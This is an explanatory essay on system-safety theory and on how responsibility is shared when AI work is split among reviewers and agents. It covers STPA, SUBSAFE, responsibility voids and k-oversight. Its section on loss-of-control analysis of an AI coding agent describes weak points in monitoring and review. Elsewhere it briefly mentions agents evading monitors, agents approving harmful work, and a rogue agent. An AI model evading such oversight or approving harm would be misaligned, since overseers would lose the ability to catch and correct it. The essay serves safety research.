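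Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as it meets certain constraints, such as keeping the power off while an access door is open. Someone or something at each level, from the regulator down to the machine, must enforce some of them. Each of these controllers acts on a model of what is happening below and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the feedback is missing or wrong, or when two controllers each assume the other is acting, as the engineers and the steel company did at the Hyatt Regency.

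On this view, approving pieces one at a time shows at best that the pieces are reliable. If the view is right, an overseer will be safe from emergent harm only after deciding what the whole system must never do and giving someone both the power and the information to prevent it. Assume-guarantee contracts do something similar for software, but Leveson's method also covers managers, regulators and what happens after the system goes into use.

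The evidence for the theory comes mostly from analyses that engineers found useful, which doesn't show that the theory prevents accidents. In a simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe. The result surprised managers, but it was not observed in a real program.

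### Analysing the lending plan from the top

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, based on Leveson's theory. An analyst starts with unacceptable losses and works down to the people and machines that could allow them.

At the hypothetical bank, one loss is that customers pay more for a loan because of their ethnic group. The corresponding constraint is that the bank must not start or continue a plan that charges clearly different prices to equally creditworthy borrowers from different groups. The analyst then lists who controls the plan and what each controller knows.

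| Controller | What it can do | What it goes by | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system that splits the task | Divide the work and assemble the plan | The profit target | Whether the assembled plan obeys the constraint |
| Each of the four reviewers | Approve or reject one piece | That piece and its business case | The other three pieces |
| Lending director | Approve, change or suspend the plan | Four approvals and a summary | Prices that comparable borrowers in each group would pay, and later do pay |

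Next, the analyst asks how each action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The director might approve a discriminatory plan, or suspend it only after the bank has sold thousands of expensive loans. The analyst then looks for causes. The main one here is that no report on prices by ethnic group reaches the director, so the director's understanding of the plan stays wrong however carefully the reviewers work.

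This method is clearly better than adding a fifth reviewer, and it needs little more than a list of who knows what. But it depends on someone naming discrimination as a loss at the start. As with a contract between pieces, the bank also cannot use it to decide how large a price difference to allow.

### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to use STPA on AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published safety argument for an AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in how agents use tools, then having software block dangerous flows of information. For example, the software could keep medical records away from a tool that posts to a public website.

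The most detailed attempt is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which combines STPA with two related methods to study an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. The paper uses public documents to describe a typical laboratory and assumes that it already has monitoring, restricted permissions and human review of code.

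Several of the identified hazards come from dividing up oversight. Reviewers judge each code change separately, and nobody judges their combined effect. Public documents describe who enforces rules on access and permitted commands, but not who writes or updates those rules. They name someone who can widen the use of a new model before its checks are complete, but nobody who can narrow it. A laboratory may have such people without saying so publicly.

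Carlucci and colleagues also describe a version of Rasmussen's drift. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the permission rules, drop alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more code. Each change makes sense, but the same pressure for speed drives them all, so the safeguards weaken together.

They have not shown that any of this happens. They had no access to a real laboratory's records, another team might have drawn the system differently, and they used language models to suggest some of the hazards. They also assume that everyone is trying to do a good job, so their account of the drift leaves out an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

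### Divided work with a good record

Many organisations divide dangerous work but rarely have a disaster. From the 1980s, researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which they called high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI systems working together on high-risk tasks would have to operate as a high-reliability organisation.

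According to Reason, the most distinctive habit of high-reliability organisations is a preoccupation with failure. They expect mistakes, rehearse familiar emergencies, try to imagine new ones, and treat each error as a sign of a wider weakness. In normal times orders come from the top, but in an emergency control passes to the experts on the spot. This switch is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, that an organisation cannot have central and local control at once.

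Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits explain the good records. The researchers who studied the habits chose organisations that were already safe, and did not check whether less safe ones had the same habits. The organisations also had easier problems than they seemed to. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few connections between them and keeps aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. The technology had changed little in decades, and safety seldom conflicted with other goals. A carrier's crew in peacetime, for example, could delay flights in bad weather.

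Letting anyone stop the work is one of the best-known safety practices, but how well it works depends on the setting. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This works because sending a plane round again is nearly always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know anything else about the ship. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. An overseer could give every reviewer of AI work the power to stop it. Stopping a plan that hasn't started is usually safe, but halting an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might be dangerous.

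The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is stronger evidence because it began after a disaster, so safety before and after it can be compared. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. At Thresher's last overhaul, a shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14% of those were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 substandard joints.

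Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. From then until 2003 it lost one, Scorpion, which the programme had not certified. Clarke Orzalli, a retired admiral who once chaired the programme's oversight committee, reports that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

A submarine is the work of many contractors and shipyards, so the programme shows that a large organisation can divide dangerous work and keep it safe. Sullivan credits several practices:

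- **A narrow aim.** The programme covers only keeping water out and getting back to the surface. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.
- **Physical evidence.** Workers sign a record of each job, and test results go with it. Without these records the Navy will not certify the work, no matter who did it or how well.
- **Control of changes.** Anyone who reopens a certified part must document the work and restore the part to its certified condition.
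- **Separate powers.** The manager who runs the project, the engineers who set the technical standards and the safety office belong to independent organisations. All three take part when the manager presents a submarine for certification, and each can stop the process.

The Navy also tests the whole submarine at sea before clearing it for unrestricted use, and many of the submarine's designers and senior managers ride along. SUBSAFE therefore supports dividing the work and then testing the whole more than it supports relying on separate checks.

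The programme has had lapses. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office to strengthen its checks, and the office's audits found discrepancies. A wider review then concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals, much as Vaughan's theory would predict. Staff now have yearly training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

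Some of the improvement might have happened without SUBSAFE. The earlier figure includes much more primitive submarines, and if better technology alone had cut losses to one every 20 years, the Navy would still have had about an 8% chance of going 50 years without a loss. Leveson and colleagues call the programme's success astounding, but doubt that other organisations could simply copy it. The Navy has no competitors, and its military and safety goals rarely conflict because a flooded submarine fails at both. The bank has neither advantage, and it would also struggle to define discrimination as precisely as the Navy defines a watertight joint.

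### How AI teams differ from shipping companies

All this research concerns people and machines that behave quite differently from language models. Some of the differences make AI work easier to investigate. An overseer can, in principle, record everything an agent reads and writes, whereas accident investigators have to rely on damaged equipment and people's memories. An overseer can also run the same task a hundred times with one instruction changed, which investigators cannot do with a ferry crossing.

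This makes it easier to compare failures with similar cases that ended well. Perrow complains that accident investigators do not make this comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues could do so for AI teams because they had records of both good and bad runs.

However, records are not automatically complete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers find hazards. The hazards it identified include the tool failing to log calls to the model, attributing documents to different versions of the model without telling anyone, and emailing a report with unresolved errors. Somebody also has to read the records. If 20 people can each review 50 changes a day, they can read everything that agents produce at 1,000 changes a day, but only a tenth of it at 10,000.

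There is little experimental evidence so far that AI agents speak up where an engineer would stay quiet, even though they have no careers to protect. In Shen and colleagues' teams, some agents objected, but others approved harmful work without comment. This is less surprising given that Vaughan didn't think fear or ambition was the main reason NASA kept flying. The people who run the agents do have careers, and they decide how much checking to pay for.

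Two other differences make AI teams more dangerous. The first is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's slices as opening and closing at random, so that they line up only by chance. Five slices with holes in the same places protect no better than one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their pair of identical models usually failed on the same tasks.

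The second is speed. Carlucci and colleagues note that AI companies have described checking their agents' work only after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the code is in use. They also question whether a delay of 30 minutes is short enough. An agent that makes one change a minute will have made 30 more by then, and other agents may have built on them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's 2018 argument that speed, opacity and competition between developers make AI systems prone to Perrow's normal accidents.

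Leveson's theory applies best despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on human weakness or random part failures, and it already counts late or missing feedback among the main causes of accidents. Perrow's two features also apply to fast teams of agents, but his belief that accidents are inevitable is less convincing for software. An overseer can often add a pause, or let agents work on a copy of the system, far more easily than an engineer could rebuild a reactor.

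Reason's idea of latent conditions also applies to AI work, since a badly written subtask misleads an agent as easily as a person. His reassuring point that layers of defence rarely all fail at once does not carry over, so an overseer who adds layers needs evidence that they fail on different tasks. This may mean using a mix of different models, ordinary code and people.

Rasmussen and Vaughan's theories apply mainly to the people around the agents, because the staff who set an agent's permissions can become used to a warning, while an agent that starts each task afresh cannot. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest how habits can build up without anyone remembering them. A coding agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and much of that code may be its own earlier work, including the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes. If reviewers miss a bias in that code, it can become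 the standard for judging later code.

This kind of drift should be easier to measure in AI work than it was on a ferry. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how long people take to act on a warning, how much code the agents produce compared with what reviewers can handle, and how many exceptions to the permission rules have built up. They suggest giving the full figures to an outside auditor, because publishing them could show attackers where the defences are weak.

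## When a harm has no responsible person, and how moving control can help

An auditor with a laboratory's full figures could show how its safeguards had weakened. It would be harder to show that anyone in particular was responsible for a harm that followed. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define exactly when somebody is, and on many of their definitions some harms have no responsible person. A few of them have also worked out when an overseer can fix this by changing who makes which decision. (They ask whether it is fair to hold someone to account afterwards, which is separate from who has to pay in law.)

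### What makes one person responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees start from three conditions for responsibility that they find in everyday morality. First, the person must have agency, the ability to act on purpose and tell right from wrong. A sleepwalker who makes a mess lacks it. Second, the person's conduct must have helped cause the outcome. Third, the person must have had a reasonable alternative. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death had none.

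An act helps cause an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events that was enough to produce that outcome. Suppose a plan needs two approvals and gets three. No single approval was essential, but any two were enough, so each of the three helped cause the plan to go ahead. An alternative action only has to make the person less likely to contribute to the bad outcome; it doesn't have to guarantee a better one.

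Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, accept that it also matters whether people knew, could have known or should have known what their actions might lead to. They set this aside by assuming that everyone knows the consequences of every combination of actions and is uncertain only about what the others will do.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) adds a condition to the definition of blame, which is that the person knew how to prevent the harm. In its example, a truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction, and a driver on the other road can avoid it by either braking or accelerating, depending on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She brakes, and they collide. She could have prevented the collision by accelerating, but she is not to blame because she didn't know that accelerating would work. A self-driving car that had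 received the truck's speed by radio and braked anyway would be to blame.

At the hypothetical bank, the advertising reviewer has agency because her approval helped to cause the discrimination and she could have withheld it. If the plan needed all four approvals, she also knew that rejecting everything was certain to prevent harm. Naumov and Tao's definition requires only that a person knew how to prevent the harm, not that she knew it was coming, so read literally, it would blame her.

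But rejecting everything is not a reasonable alternative when most plans are harmless. Once the bank also expects her to let harmless plans through, she is in the driver's position. One of her two verdicts is right, but she cannot know which from the piece in front of her. Without that knowledge, she has no reasonable alternative to approving a piece that looks fine.

### A plan that every reviewer opposes

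Responsibility can also disappear when every reviewer sees all of the work. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third reviewer, Cara, each read an entire AI-written program. Under the rules, the program must be accurate, secure and lawful. The reviewers vote on each requirement separately, and the program goes into use if it gets a majority in all three votes.

| | Accurate? | Secure? | Lawful? | Should it go into use? |
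|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program passes each test by two votes to one and goes into use, although all three reviewers think it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes the same pattern in a hiring committee that invites a candidate every member would have turned down.

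If the program does harm, it is hard to say who is responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that in such a case none of the members may be, because each gave an honest opinion on every test and opposed the result. He concluded that the group itself must be responsible, as an agent in its own right. Otherwise, he warned, people could organise themselves to serve their own interests and leave nobody responsible for the harm.

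Braham and van Hees disagree, because Ana could have voted "no" on all three tests. Ben voted against the program on security and Cara voted against it on lawfulness, so Ana's votes would have made it fail both. Ben and Cara could have done the same. All three passed up a better way to avoid the outcome, so all three are responsible for it.

This reply works only if Ana may vote against her real opinion. Braham and van Hees think she may, since voting is often strategic, and they say a rule against it would itself create the gap in responsibility. But there are good reasons for such a rule in a safety review. If Ana reports that secure code is insecure, the developers will waste time looking for a flaw that isn't there, and anyone who later relies on the record will be misled.

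A better solution would be to add a fourth vote on whether the program should go into use, which would give Ana an honest way to object. The program would fail that vote three to none. Barnes and Christiano did something similar when they let debaters challenge what a set of true claims implied together. The drawback is that the developers would receive a rejected program that had passed every test, and would have to ask each reviewer what was wrong with it.

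Duijf and Van De Putte prove that if people may vote untruthfully, a committee like Ana's always has a responsible member when it approves something. Other voting rules can still leave nobody responsible. In their example, three experts vote on a farm policy. The policy should go ahead only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus if the country needs one and no surplus otherwise.

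All three experts answer that the policy creates no inequality, that it will produce a surplus and that the country doesn't need one, so the committee rejects it. Even if the rejection was a mistake, none of the experts is responsible for it, because each did as much as possible to avoid it. They did not know how their colleagues would vote, and no other vote would have been at least as good in every case. For example, answering "no surplus" would have helped the policy if the other two were divided about the surplus and agreed that the country didn't need one, but would have defeated it if they were divided about the surplus and agreed that the country did need one.

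This cannot happen if each answer always counts in the same direction, as when passing a test can only help a program. In the farm example, a surplus counts for the policy in some circumstances and against it in others. Harm by interaction often has this form, as with the two engineers who had to use the same units. Duijf and Van De Putte studied committees in which everyone votes on every question, so their proof does not directly cover reviewers who each see one piece. But it suggests that interactions make it harder to find a responsible person as well as to see the harm.

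### No gaps without fragments

People who contribute to one outcome can be responsible for different features of it, which Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility. In their example, a hiring committee is split equally between Alice and Ben, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Members who voted for Alice are partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of members who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

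Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only by allowing responsibility to be fragmented. They define a dictator as someone who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

The central step of the proof assumes that everyone who is responsible for anything must be responsible for exactly the same features of the outcome. A person who did everything possible to avoid one feature is not responsible for that feature, and so cannot be responsible for any other. If everybody did everything possible to avoid some feature, even if they chose different ones, nobody is responsible for anything. Braham and van Hees show that this situation can always arise unless one person has the power to settle the outcome.

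The theorem covers a large class of procedures, including single votes and long chains of decisions, but it has several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
- Only individuals can be responsible, and all their alternatives are reasonable.
- Everyone knows which outcome each combination of choices leads to.
- Almost any description of the outcome counts as a feature, even a trivial one.
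- The choice that makes a person most likely to contribute to a feature also makes that person least likely to contribute to its absence.

Braham and van Hees admit that it may be hard to establish when the last assumption holds. The theorem also shows only that a void or fragmentation occurs in some possible course of events, which may be unlikely.

Fragmentation is normal in divided oversight and often useful, since the person who checks commissions should answer for commissions. It becomes a problem when part of the outcome is left out, as at the bank, where nobody answers for the higher prices that one ethnic group pays. The theorem implies that the bank should not look for a rule that always makes all four people equally responsible for everything, because only a dictator could guarantee that without leaving voids. The bank can still give someone the job of answering for those higher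 prices.

Braham and van Hees also prefer fragmentation to voids, which they say would let culpable managers escape blame after disasters like Bhopal. But they warn that fragmented responsibility is hard to compare. If one reviewer is responsible for the surcharge and another for the branch closures, someone has to decide which contributed more to the discrimination, and both reviewers have a reason to dispute the decision.

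The assumption about knowledge is the most doubtful one when oversight is divided. Braham and van Hees recognise that a void can arise when everyone has a justified but false belief about the situation. They once argued that this requires conditions so peculiar that committees need not worry about it, but later conceded that the argument is not very convincing in other settings. A reviewer who sees only one acceptable piece of a plan will often be justified in believing that the plan is harmless, and in cases like the bank's that belief is false.

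In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) reach a related result for decisions with two outcomes, using a stricter definition of responsibility. They hold a person responsible only if that person could, at some point, have guaranteed the opposite outcome. When everyone can see all the earlier decisions, every outcome has a responsible person only if every possible sequence of decisions includes a point where one person can settle the matter either way. For example, a dean who passes an unpopular decision to a committee remains responsible for it, because the dean could have decided it alone. The committee's members, who vote by secret ballot, are not responsible under this definition, because none of them could have guaranteed either result.

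Naumov and Tao's other example is the American procedure for launching nuclear missiles, in which the president gives the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the missiles are not launched, none of them is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a launch. Similarly, when any reviewer can block a plan, each can stop a bad plan but none can get a good one approved alone. An overseer who worries only about harmful approvals can therefore avoid responsibility gaps without creating a dictator, provided the reviewers can tell which plans are harmful.

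### How responsibility changes with the number of people

People often feel that someone who voted with a large majority is less responsible for the result than someone who cast the deciding vote. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* quantifies this. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that person's choice to decide the outcome.

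Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice would have mattered only if five of the others had voted the other way, making the result 6 to 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone. These six degrees add up to 6, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total.

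The approval rule therefore affects how responsible each reviewer is. If 11 reviewers decide by majority and all approve a harmful plan, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the plan needs every reviewer's approval, each has a degree of 1. The measure can also seem too lenient. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, one person taking the money was enough to kill all the group's mice. If all eight members took it, each would have a degree of only 1/8, although each did the same thing as a lone taker, who would have a degree of 1.

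Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, to allow for what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets and nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

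The calculation can also use what a person should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of this side effect, the degree of blame based on the doctor's own knowledge is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when it is based on what a careful doctor would have known.

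Suppose the bank's plan needed every approval, and the risk-pricing reviewer thought there was a 1% chance that the other pieces would make the surcharge discriminatory. Her degree of blame is then 0.01. If a competent reviewer would have put the chance at 30%, her degree of blame by that standard is 0.3. These figures are invented, and in practice people would argue about the 30%. But they would then be arguing about how much someone in her job should have suspected, which is the right question. Chockler and Halpern do not offer this method as a full measure of moral blame, because it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

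### Closing a gap by moving control

An overseer can arrange the decisions in advance so that any harm is one somebody could have prevented, instead of measuring responsibility afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call an arrangement k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. They count an agent as responsible if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

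The main example has three lakes and three factories, and each factory has a load of pollutant to get rid of. Factory F1 can dump its load in lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, which counts as harm.

If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. For example, whatever F1 does, F2 and F3 might both choose lake C. So nobody is responsible for any harm. Suppose instead that they choose in order, and each can see the earlier choices.

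| F1 chooses | F2 chooses | What F3 can do | Who could have prevented a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Save all the fish by choosing C | F3 |
| A | C | Nothing, since both A and C already have one load | Nobody |
| B | B | Nothing, since lake B already has two loads | Nobody |
| B | C | Save all the fish by choosing A | F3 |

F3 has two choices in each row, so there are eight possible endings. Six of them are harmful, and in four of those six nobody could have guaranteed a safe result. F2 made the harm unavoidable in these four cases, but that doesn't make it responsible, because it could never have guaranteed that the fish would survive. F3 could still have made the wrong choice.

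Putting two factories under one company may close the gap, depending on which two. A company that owns F1 and F2 cannot guarantee safety, because F3 chooses last and can always choose a lake already in use. Combining F1 and F3 does not work either, because F2 can cause harm whichever lake F1 chooses. But if one company, Purple, owns F2 and F3, it can always save the fish. It can use B and C if F1 chooses A, or C and A if F1 chooses B. Purple is therefore responsible for every harmful ending, which closes the gap.

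One responsible agent may not be enough if that agent is unreliable. Mohsen and Naumov therefore extend the example to six factories that choose in order. Each lake now has four factories on its shores, and its fish die only if all four put a load in it. An AI agent called Pink decides for the first three factories, and another called Purple decides for the last three. Pink can put one load in each lake. Purple can then add at most two more to any lake, for a total of three, so the fish survive whatever Purple does. Purple can protect the fish from Pink in the same way. Both agents are responsible for any harm, so this is 2-oversight.

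Mohsen and Naumov prove in general that if any way of sharing out the decisions gives k-oversight, then some way of sharing them among only k agents does too. Their test for whether k-oversight is possible works backwards from the harmful endings and assigns each position the fewest avoidable mistakes that separate it from certain harm. One move can lower this number by at most one, and there is always a move that does not lower it. K-oversight is possible exactly when every starting position has a number of at least k.

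The same numbers can be used to share out the decisions. One agent makes all the decisions at positions one mistake away from certain harm, another makes those at positions two mistakes away, and so on up to k. Harm can then happen only if every agent makes an avoidable mistake. In the three-factory example, the starting position is one mistake away from certain harm, so no rearrangement could make two agents responsible for every harm.

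The test runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of positions. This makes it practical for small procedures. But 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can lead to more than a billion endings, and a large AI project involves far more decisions than that. Someone would also have to specify in advance which endings are harmful, which the bank had not thought to do.

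According to Mohsen and Naumov, 2-oversight defends against a single rogue agent. This is true if the other agent uses its power, but Darley and Latané's experiment suggests that people who could each prevent a harm may leave it to one another. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents in a 2-oversight arrangement would behave better.

### Control without information

Purple can save the fish only because it sees what F1 has done. Mohsen and Naumov's model allows every decision to depend on all the earlier ones. Suppose instead F1's choice were secret. If Purple sends its loads to B and C, the fish survive if F1 chose A and die if F1 chose B. If it sends them to C and A, the opposite is true. Its other two options kill the fish whatever F1 chose. Purple still controls both factories, but it no longer has a strategy it knows will work.

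Naumov and Tao's 2025 paper uses drawing straws to show why responsibility should depend on what an agent knew. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. One of the two picks would give Bob the straw he wants, but it would be absurd to hold him responsible for missing it. An agent is therefore responsible for a harm only if it knew a strategy for preventing it, meaning one that works in every situation the agent could not tell apart from the real one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) likewise defines one kind of responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome given what the agent knew.

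With that requirement, the number of harmful endings for which nobody is responsible depends on both control and information.

| Who controls F2 and F3 | Nobody can see earlier choices | Everyone can see earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| One company | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A factory that acts last but cannot see the earlier choices is in the same position as one that chooses at the same time as the others. Moving control makes no difference in the first column, and information alone closes only part of the gap.

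Requiring a guarantee may be too strict. Mohsen and Naumov mention a case in which three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat, but most people would hold all three responsible because each could have voted to spare it. Under this looser standard, people are responsible if they did not make the best available effort. This does not help with the factories, though. If F3 knows nothing about the others' choices, lake A is better in some cases and lake C in others, so neither choice is clearly the better effort.

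If the bank's plan needed all four approvals, each reviewer could have stopped the harm, so the bank would score well on Mohsen and Naumov's measure, with 4-oversight. But a reviewer who saw only one piece could be sure of stopping the harm only by rejecting everything. If blocking a harmless plan also counts as a bad outcome, none of the four had a strategy that would reliably avoid both kinds of mistake, so none of them would be responsible.

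Information is sometimes easy to supply. Purple needs to learn only whether F1 chose A or B, just as the reviewer with a limit of 10 needed only the message "8 used". The bank's director would need far more. The more a decision-maker has to know about the other pieces, the closer they come to reviewing the whole, which may be more than one person can do.

This limits how much an overseer can achieve by moving control. Moving control works well when a short message can show what the earlier pieces have done, or when whoever is in control can test the finished result, as the safety lead could in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments.

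### The person who divided the work

Naumov and Tao's 2018 definition of blame covers groups as well as individuals. It treats a group as knowing everything that follows from its members' combined knowledge. The bank's four reviewers could therefore be to blame as a group even if none of them is to blame alone, because their combined information would have revealed the discrimination and a way to avoid it. This is a precise version of the problem of many hands. Blaming the group is rather harsh, though, since the bank had given the reviewers no way to combine what they knew.

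The designer who kept the four reviewers apart is an obvious person to blame instead. The designer chose what each reviewer would see, and could have predicted that reviewers who couldn't see one another's work would miss any harm that came from the combination. The designer did not need to foresee discrimination in particular, only that the reviewers would be unaware of something that might matter.

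Some formal theories allow for this kind of responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov describe second-order responsibility, which Shi introduced in 2024. It applies when nobody could have guaranteed a safe result, but someone could have guaranteed that any harm would have a responsible person. This is true of F2 in all four cases without a responsible factory. F2 could have left F3 with a safe choice, and F3 would then have been responsible for any harm. Similarly, the designer of a review often cannot guarantee that a plan will be harmless, but can usually make sure that someone has both the information to recognise a harm and the power to stop it.

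The designer differs from the dean who hands a decision to a committee, because the dean could have made the decision alone, whereas people divide AI work because nobody can judge all of it. It would therefore be unfair to hold the designer responsible for every harm that a perfect reviewer of the whole would have found. The conditions for responsibility apply to designers too, so it matters what reasonable alternatives they had. The bank could easily have told the reviewers what the whole plan was for and priced loans for some imaginary borrowers before the plan took effect. A designer who did neither has a weak excuse for missing the harm, while one who did both has a much stronger one.

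Some ignorance is also hard to foresee. In the Dutch example of the firefighters' outfits, the fire brigade's director could reasonably have asked how a new material would react to washing. But if the material had passed every standard test and turned carcinogenic only with one unusual brand of washing powder, it would be hard to say what the director should have done differently. Blaming whoever divided the work reduces the number of harms without a responsible person, but some will remain.

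Even when the designer is at fault, that fault may not account for the whole harm. The bank's designer is responsible for leaving out a check on the combined plan, but that alone does not make the designer as much to blame for the discrimination as someone who intended it. This is another case of fragmented responsibility, and the designer's share may look small compared with what the borrowers lost.

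In many AI systems, an orchestrator agent, rather than a person, decides how to divide the work. It may do so in seconds, in a way that no employee chose or looked at. If only people can be responsible, the question is whether those who set up the orchestrator are responsible. They could not have predicted each split, but they could have predicted that it would split tasks and that its sub-agents would see only parts of them. They could have required it to pass on the limits that apply to the whole task, or to send the finished result to someone with the authority to reject it. However, several teams may have built and configured the orchestrator, and each may have assumed that another would add these requirements. The problem of many hands can then recur among the designers, unless one of them has been assigned to add the requirements.

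## Proposals for assigning duties and liability

Deciding in advance who holds a duty is one way to stop designers from each leaving it to the others. Researchers have proposed several schemes for doing so, and the European Union has written two of its own into law. But an assignment can do harm if it falls on someone who just happened to be close to the failure.

### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term moral crumple zone for such a person. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that human operators in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

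One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand at that height.

The nearest human can also be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators found that its software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing, and that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

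To avoid creating a crumple zone, a scheme has to name someone who has the information to recognise the harm, the authority to stop it and enough time to do both. The lending director at the hypothetical bank has the authority but lacks the information and the time.

### Agreeing on duties before the work starts

Finding the people involved does not settle how to divide responsibility among them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested identifying them by asking who supervises an automated car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) objects that the answers may be different people, who may work for different companies and have no shared plan.

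The people involved could try to agree on who has which duties. *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks* (Doorn, 2010) describes a procedure for research teams that span several organisations, where nobody has the authority to assign duties. Team members may disagree about what makes someone responsible. One might think that researchers answer only for what is in their job descriptions, and another that they should act on any risk they understand. Doorn proposes that they can leave this dispute open if they agree on a fair way to distribute the duties.

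The procedure borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different moral views could accept the same basic rules. He called their shared ground an overlapping consensus. In Doorn's version, participants first look for a distribution of duties that they can justify to one another. Each then checks whether it also fits their own moral beliefs. Everyone with a reasonable stake must be able to take part on equal terms and raise unwelcome arguments. Participants must also recognise one another's views as legitimate, which may require them to rethink their own.

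Doorn tried this with a project developing sensors to monitor people with chronic lung disease at home. Interviews with 13 representatives of the project's partners produced a list of eight issues, such as how secure the system should be and who should monitor its risks. Eight participants then met in a room where they could discuss and vote anonymously by computer. They assigned each issue to one of the project's activities or marked it as outside the project, discussed the results and repeated the exercise. Doorn concluded that the procedure was useful for encouraging discussion of what a fair distribution would be. This does not show that the procedure makes a project safer.

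The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral theories should expect to agree, because their views may not overlap, or the overlap may not answer the question at hand. Lohse (2023) notes in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* that Rawls did not examine in detail when such a consensus is possible or likely. Doorn's partial answer is that people who disagree about principles can still agree about particular duties. This seems plausible at the bank, where the four reviewers might all want someone to check the combined plan, even if for different reasons.

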